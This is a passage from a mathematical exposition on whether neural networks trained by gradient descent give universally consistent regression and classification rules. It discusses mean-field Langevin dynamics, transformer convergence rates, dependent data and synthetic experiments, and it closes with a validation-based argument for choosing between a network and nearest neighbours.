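They checked the equation on two classes of 40-dimensional Gaussian inputs with the same centre, one with standard deviation 1.8 and the other 0.2. The lengths of the weight vectors in a network of 800 neurons closely followed the predicted distribution throughout training.

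Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in the same year that if training an infinitely wide network converges, the limit is a global minimiser, provided the activation is suitable and the starting weights are sufficiently spread out. Convergence need not be assumed if each training step also shrinks the weights slightly and adds Gaussian noise to them. Mei and colleagues prove that the distribution of weights then generally converges to the minimiser of the risk plus two penalties, one on large weights and one on distributions that are too concentrated. The number of steps needed does not depend on the width. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) reviews the later work on this method, called mean-field Langevin dynamics.

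### Why reaching the minimum is not yet consistency

If the training objective is the empirical risk, its global minimiser may fit the noise. The same limitation applies to *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025), which proves that the training loss converges under gradient descent outside the tangent-kernel setting, for a class of networks that includes transformers. The guarantee also weakens as the closest training inputs get closer together, which happens as a random sample from a bounded region grows.

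With a fresh example at every step, the network can't overfit in this way. But the mean-field theorems fix one distribution and let the width and training time go to infinity. A universally consistent rule needs a single schedule for increasing them that works for all distributions.

For bounded responses, noisy training seems to offer such a schedule. Suppose the weights and biases stay in a bounded region, and the objective is the empirical risk plus λ times the relative entropy between ρ and the uniform distribution. A consistency proof could then go as follows:

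- If the region grows slowly with n, the gap between risk and empirical risk tends to zero.
- Spreading each neuron of a good finite network over a tiny ball of weights hardly changes its predictions and gives it a finite entropy. The penalty on it therefore vanishes as λ tends to zero.
- The standard bounds on training time depend on λ and on the limits for the weights, activation and responses, but on nothing else about the distribution.

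Lowering λ slowly and training for long enough should therefore give a universally consistent rule. A full proof would also have to control the errors from finite width and finite steps.

The training time would be far too long for practical use, however. If the responses, output weights and activation all lie between −1 and 1, the general bound contains a factor of e^(8/λ), which is about 5 × 10³⁴ for λ = 0.1. In that much time, noise alone can move every neuron through the whole region. The guarantee would then come from random search, much as Drews and Kohler's comes from random starting weights, and would provide little evidence about whether gradients find useful features.

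There is stronger evidence that learning features helps when the distribution is restricted. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) considers Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and a target that depends only on the input's component along one unknown direction. When λ is small, the trained neurons concentrate around that direction, even though the entropy penalty favours spreading them out. If the target's shape suits the network, the excess risk is of order d/n up to logarithmic factors. Halving it then takes about twice as much data, compared with 64 times as much at Stone's rate for ten variables and p = 1.

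Shang and colleagues also show by counterexample that the same training without biases can fail to adapt to the direction when the target's shape does not suit the network. Their theorem concerns the long-time limit of an infinitely wide network, so it doesn't provide a practical schedule.

### Transformers trained by gradient descent

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention to pass information between positions. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2023) proves a convergence rate for transformers that are trained to classify sequences, using gradient descent on the logistic loss.

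Their classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of many transformers, with nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. Such a sum can't match random labels better than the best single transformer in it, up to a change of sign, so the bound on the estimation error doesn't grow with the number of transformers.

That number must grow faster than e^(√n·(log n)³), which is about 10⁴²⁴ for 100 examples, because some of the random transformers must start with useful weights. After each step, the algorithm also moves the inner weights back if they leave a small ball around their starting values.

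The theorem assumes that the probability of each label is a composition of smooth functions with few inputs. If each of these functions has two inputs and changes by at most a constant times the change in its inputs, the excess classification risk is of order n^(−1/8), up to logarithms. Halving that risk takes about 256 times as much data, or about 16 times as much if almost every label is nearly certain. The exponent does not depend on the length of the sequence. According to *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, nobody knows whether gradient descent can exploit such compositions without an exponentially large network or exponentially many steps.

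The theorem's transformers also differ from ordinary ones in that each attention head takes information only from the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over positions. Kohler and Krzyżak remark that their result still holds if gradient descent changes only the weights of the sum. This is representation guessing again, so the theorem doesn't explain what training does inside a practical transformer.

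### Data that are not independent

Consistency theorems usually assume independent examples, but weather on consecutive days is dependent, and so are sentences from the same document. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* proves that gradient descent can still come within a factor of n^ε of Stone's rate, for any ε > 0, when the dependence fades quickly as examples get farther apart.

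The condition is exponential β-mixing. The β-mixing coefficient at lag s measures how much knowledge of all examples up to some time can change the probabilities for the example s steps later, and it must shrink exponentially in s. One sequence with this property is

X_{t+1} = (X_t + e_{t+1})/√2,

where X₁ and the e_t are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between two values s steps apart is 2^(−s/2), or about 0.001 after 20 steps. Examples separated by a gap of order (log n)² are almost independent, so the dependence costs only logarithmic factors, which the n^ε term absorbs. The theorem requires bounded inputs, which one can get here by taking arctangents.

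It also requires a smooth regression function, identically distributed examples, and a new example that is independent of the whole sample. It therefore doesn't cover data whose distribution drifts over time. No method can be universally consistent without some such restriction. Andrew Nobel proved in 1999 that no rule is consistent for every stationary ergodic process, even if all inputs and responses lie between 0 and 1. In such a process, the probabilities don't change over time and long-run averages converge, but the dependence between examples may fade arbitrarily slowly.

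### Experiments with a known regression function

*Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* uses synthetic data to compare fairly ordinary trained networks with the true regression function. These networks, which the paper also compares with its pruned network, had logistic activations and a standard random initialization with zero biases. They were trained with full-batch Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. A held-out fifth of the data was used to choose the width, from 10 to 200 neurons per layer, and the number of steps, from 500 to 5,000.

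The target was again the four-piece curve, with inputs between −1 and 1. The table gives the median excess risk at the lower noise level.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hidden layer | 0.0194 | 0.0181 | 0.0179 |
| 3 hidden layers | 0.0045 | 0.0024 | 0.0019 |
| 5 hidden layers | 0.0044 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0035 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 |

The Bayes risk at this noise level is about 0.011. With 400 examples, the networks with five hidden layers had a risk about 12% above it, while those with one hidden layer had more than 2.5 times the Bayes risk.

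Four times as much data barely helped the networks with one hidden layer, so noise in the sample can't be their main problem. A likely cause of their error is the curve's jump of 0.5 at x = −0.5. Adam changes each weight by at most roughly 0.001 per step, which limits the total change to about 5 over 5,000 steps. A logistic neuron with an input weight of 5 needs a distance of about 0.9 to rise from 10% to 90% of its height, so it blurs the jump. Deeper networks can produce steeper slopes by multiplying weights across layers. More steps or a higher learning rate might have helped the networks with one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show that they are inconsistent.

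Kohler and Krzyżak ran a similar comparison on 25 samples of 100 examples each. Networks with two, four and six hidden layers, trained with Adam, had median errors of 0.0080, 0.0099 and 0.0100. A smoothing spline had a median error of 0.0038, and their own theory-based network, with 800 subnetworks, had 0.0034. The Adam networks' initial weights came from the same wide ranges as the theory-based network's, which is not a standard initialization.

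The starting weights can make a large difference. In one plotted example, a network with four layers of 20 neurons and standard starting weights learned only a constant, though networks with three and five hidden layers did well with standard starting weights. In the theory-based network, drawing the inner weights from −2 to 2 gave errors of about 0.01, while ranges of −20 to 20 or wider gave about 0.003. Training hardly changes these weights, so the improvement must come mainly from better random features.

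Over-parameterisation did little harm in these tests. Going from 200 to 800 subnetworks halved the median error, from 0.0065 to 0.0032. With 1,600 subnetworks, or 272,000 weights for 100 examples, it was 0.0036. But all these experiments used one input variable and one curve, so they can't show whether a procedure works for every distribution.

### Choosing between a network and nearest neighbours

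A held-out sample can make any training procedure part of a universally consistent rule. Suppose first that all responses lie between −B and B. The combined rule has four steps:

1. Split the sample into a training part and m held-out examples, and let both parts grow without limit.
2. Train the network on the training part in any way, and clip its predictions to between −B and B. Call the result f.
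3. On the same part, compute a k-nearest-neighbour predictor g, with k chosen to satisfy Stone's two conditions.
4. Calculate the average held-out losses H(f) and H(g), and return the predictor with the smaller one.

Given the training part, f and g are fixed functions. Each held-out loss lies between 0 and 4B², so H(f) and H(g) have means R(f) and R(g) and standard deviations of at most 2B²/√m. If the rule returns f, then H(f) ≤ H(g), and therefore

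R(f) − R(g) ≤ [R(f) − H(f)] + [H(g) − R(g)].

If it returns g, there is nothing to prove. In expectation, each bracket has an absolute value of at most 2B²/√m, so

expected excess risk of the combined rule ≤ expected excess risk of g + 4B²/√m.

By Stone's theorem, the first term on the right tends to zero, and so does the second. The combined rule is therefore weakly consistent for every distribution with responses in this range.

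For classification, where each loss is 0 or 1, the extra term is 1/√m, which is one percentage point with 10,000 held-out examples. For regression with unbounded responses, we can clip both predictors at a level B_n that grows to infinity slowly enough that B_n⁴/m tends to zero. With this clipping, the argument works whenever E[Y²] is finite, because the choice depends only on the difference between the two losses, in which Y² cancels.

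Stopping on a validation set is like choosing k on held-out data, except that the candidates are the networks at different training times. It gives consistency for bounded losses if there are not too many candidates and at least one is good at each large sample size. In Holzmüller and Steinwart's examples, no training time gives a good network, so a validation set can't help. For the kernels that Haas and colleagues study, stopping before the predictor fits the noise can be enough. The validation argument doesn't cover the common practice of retraining on the whole sample after choosing the settings.

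The proof does not depend on how the network f was trained. The network could have a fixed width and zero biases, or it could fit every noisy response. If such a network outperforms nearest neighbours at every feasible sample size, the combined rule will almost always return the network, so adding nearest neighbours changes almost nothing in practice. The combined rule is still universally consistent, and it would be even if f were untrained.
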